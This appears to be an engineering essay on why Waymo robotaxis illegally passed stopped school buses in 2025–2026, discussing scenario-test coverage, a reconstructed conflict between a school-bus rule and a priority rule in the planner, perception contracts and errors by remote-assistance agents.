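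In January, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident that it performed better than human drivers around school buses. In the same statement, quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, he said that human drivers in Austin had once illegally passed school buses more than 10,000 times a year. CBS News counted at least four violations by Waymo in the roughly seven school weeks since the update, or about 20 a year at that rate. Waymo's rate per encounter would be lower than that of human drivers only if its cars made up more than about 0.2 per cent of the vehicles that encounter stopped school buses in Austin. The comparison therefore requires knowing how often Waymo's cars encounter stopped school buses, and NHTSA requested this figure for each car in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

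The Austin district had asked for a simpler remedy, which was for Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, when the district's buses were operating. That would have narrowed the ODD so that the cars hardly ever met a school bus, whatever the cause of the failures. It would also have taken the service off the road for more than eight hours every school day, and Waymo refused.

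### What scenario coverage would have shown

One test with a stopped school bus is enough to cover that category. The August release could have passed such a test if it ended as soon as the car stopped, because the fault affected what the car did after stopping.

Driving scenarios typically last around ten seconds, which can be too short to test whether a car keeps waiting for a school bus. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving* reports that, according to the school district, a bus in one Austin case had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute when the car passed it. A useful test has to continue until the bus retracts its stop arm and check throughout whether the car is still waiting.

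The label "stopped school bus" also covers buses showing different signals. NHTSA's questions cover buses that are preparing to load, loading or finishing, as well as any bus with its stop arm extended. The stop arm is on the left side of the bus, so a car approaching from a side street on the right, as in Atlanta, may not see it. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that in December Waymo and the Austin district reviewed data collection on "various light patterns and conditions", so the company evidently considered the signals worth studying.

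If a tester distinguishes four signal states, four directions of approach, short and long waits, and whether another priority vehicle is behind the car, there are 64 combinations. A single test then covers 100 per cent of the category but 1.6 per cent of the combinations.

Even all 64 might not be enough, because the decisive factor in Waymo's explanation is whether the car judges itself to be in the way. That judgement could change from one software release to the next, even with the same bus on the same street. A scenario description cannot set the judgement directly, but testers can record it in every run. They could then count a pair of rules as covered only if both applied at the same moment in at least one run. Thirty rules form 435 pairs. Before August, such a count might have shown that the tests never included a car that was waiting for a school bus and also judged itself to be in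 the way.

A tester drawing school-bus encounters at random would have needed roughly 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance of including a violation. This estimate assumes two violations a week in 2,000 encounters, or one in 1,000. The figure of 2,000 is a guess based on Peña's mention of "thousands" of encounters a week across the United States. The true violation rate was probably higher, since many violations go unrecorded. Simulating 3,000 encounters is feasible for a company with Waymo's recordings, but it would have to repeat the tests with each new release, because passing results from the July software provide little evidence about a fault introduced in August.

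The recall filing does not describe the tests that Waymo ran before the August release. The company's most detailed public account of its scenario testing is *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). Kusano, Beatty and colleagues take scenarios from human crash data, Waymo's own driving and expert knowledge, and run them in simulation. In each scenario, another road user creates a conflict that calls for urgent evasive action. They compare the car's collisions and serious injuries with those of a simulated human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict.

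That method is meant for emergencies forced on the car, whereas the mistake at a school bus is to drive off when the car should wait. There is also no collision to count if the car passes the bus without hitting anyone. Even complete coverage under this method would therefore have provided almost no evidence about the fault. Waymo also simulates difficult junctions and unusual behaviour on the road, according to a company news release quoted by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, so a different set of tests may have included school buses.

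In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The cause may be unrelated to the school-bus fault, but a test that ends when the car stops would miss both failures. That is a good reason to treat "wait until released" as a separate scenario category, with buses, police officers and road workers as variants.

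### Two rules that conflict

Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB has described the case in terms of contracts. The two contracts below are a reconstruction from Waymo's filing and not the company's actual specifications. They apply to the planner, the software that decides what the car does next:

- *School-bus rule.* Assumption: a school bus ahead is signalling. Guarantee: the car stays stopped.
- *Priority rule.* Assumption: the car is in the way of a priority vehicle. Guarantee: the car drives on.

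Since both apply to the same component, they combine by conjunction, and the planner has to meet each guarantee whenever its assumption holds.

| Bus is signalling | Car is judged to be in the way | School-bus rule | Priority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No demand | No demand |
| Yes | No | Stay stopped | No demand |
| No | Yes | No demand | Drive on |
| Yes | Yes | Stay stopped | Drive on |

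No action satisfies both rules in the last row. The combined contract is still formally consistent because it has a non-empty implementation, a planner model that permits only behaviours in which the last row never occurs. A real planner cannot block its inputs, so engineers need the stricter check for receptiveness, which tests whether the planner has a permitted response to every input it may receive. The combined contract fails this check, and software could detect the conflict from the two rules alone.

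This check would not depend on how often the last row occurs. If the rules had this form before August, the conflict already existed, but the old prediction software triggered it rarely or never, so thousands of tests might have passed without revealing it. Rechecking only the changed component in August might not have helped either. A contract for the prediction software would probably have required a certain accuracy, and the new version could have been more accurate on average while more often predicting that a bus driver wanted to move.

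Once the conflict is known, engineers can resolve it by adding "and no school bus ahead is signalling" to the assumption of the priority rule. Waymo's description of its correction suggests that it did something similar. But if the school-bus rule takes precedence and requires the car to stay stopped, the car will block an ambulance that comes up behind it. A guarantee of "do not pass the bus" would be better than "stay stopped", because it would let the car pull over to the kerb without endangering the children.

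Arguably, the rules did not conflict, because a bus that is loading children is not about to move, so a car that waits for it is not in its way. On this reading, the priority rule was fine and the prediction was wrong. Waymo's filing supports both this reading and the view that the rules conflicted, since a change in prediction triggered the fault and a change in priorities corrected it. If the prediction was wrong, the prediction software needs a contract that forbids it from ever reporting that a signalling bus is about to drive off. The precedence rule is still needed, because an ambulance behind the car can create a real conflict even when every prediction is correct.

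A contract check also requires written rules. It is unclear from the filing whether the planner follows explicit rules or learned this behaviour from data. With a learned planner, engineers could still check their requirements for conflicts, but they would need tests to find out which requirement the network follows in the last row. They would also have to decide how to resolve each conflict, and there would be many. Thirty rules form 435 pairs, and many of these pairs conflict in some conceivable situation, such as a rule against crossing the centre line and a rule to leave room for a cyclist.

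### Misread signals and wrong answers

Resolving the conflict between the rules would not help a car that fails to recognise the signals. The planner would receive the input "no signalling bus", apply the rules correctly and drive on. Such a failure could plausibly have contributed to the Atlanta case, given the car's position beside the bus. Preventing it requires a perception contract that specifies the directions and lighting conditions in which the car must recognise the signals, and what it must report when its view is blocked. A runtime monitor that forbids the car to pass any bus with an extended stop arm would have the same weakness if it relied on the same cameras.

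The case of 12 January shows a different gap. The car stopped, and its question to the agent shows that its software had at least registered a possible signalling school bus. If the software treated the agent's "No" as true, the planner would have treated the school-bus rule as no longer applicable. A contract for the whole system has to include the agent as a component, with an assumption about the pictures the agent receives and a guarantee about the answers. No proof can establish that guarantee, so Waymo would have to measure how often agents are wrong. For example, if the cars asked about 200 buses a week and the agents wrongly answered "No" for about one in 200, there would be about one violation a week even with perfect software.

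Waymo could require the car to have its own evidence before it passes the bus, such as a clear view of a retracted stop arm. Some wrong answers would then have no effect. However, the car asks for help when it is unsure, so it would sometimes lack this evidence and stay stuck behind a parked bus that nobody is using. An answer can also become outdated. If an agent correctly answers "No" and the driver switches on the red lights two seconds later, the car must not act on the answer. A contract for remote assistance therefore has to limit how long an answer is valid and require the car to check the bus again before it moves.
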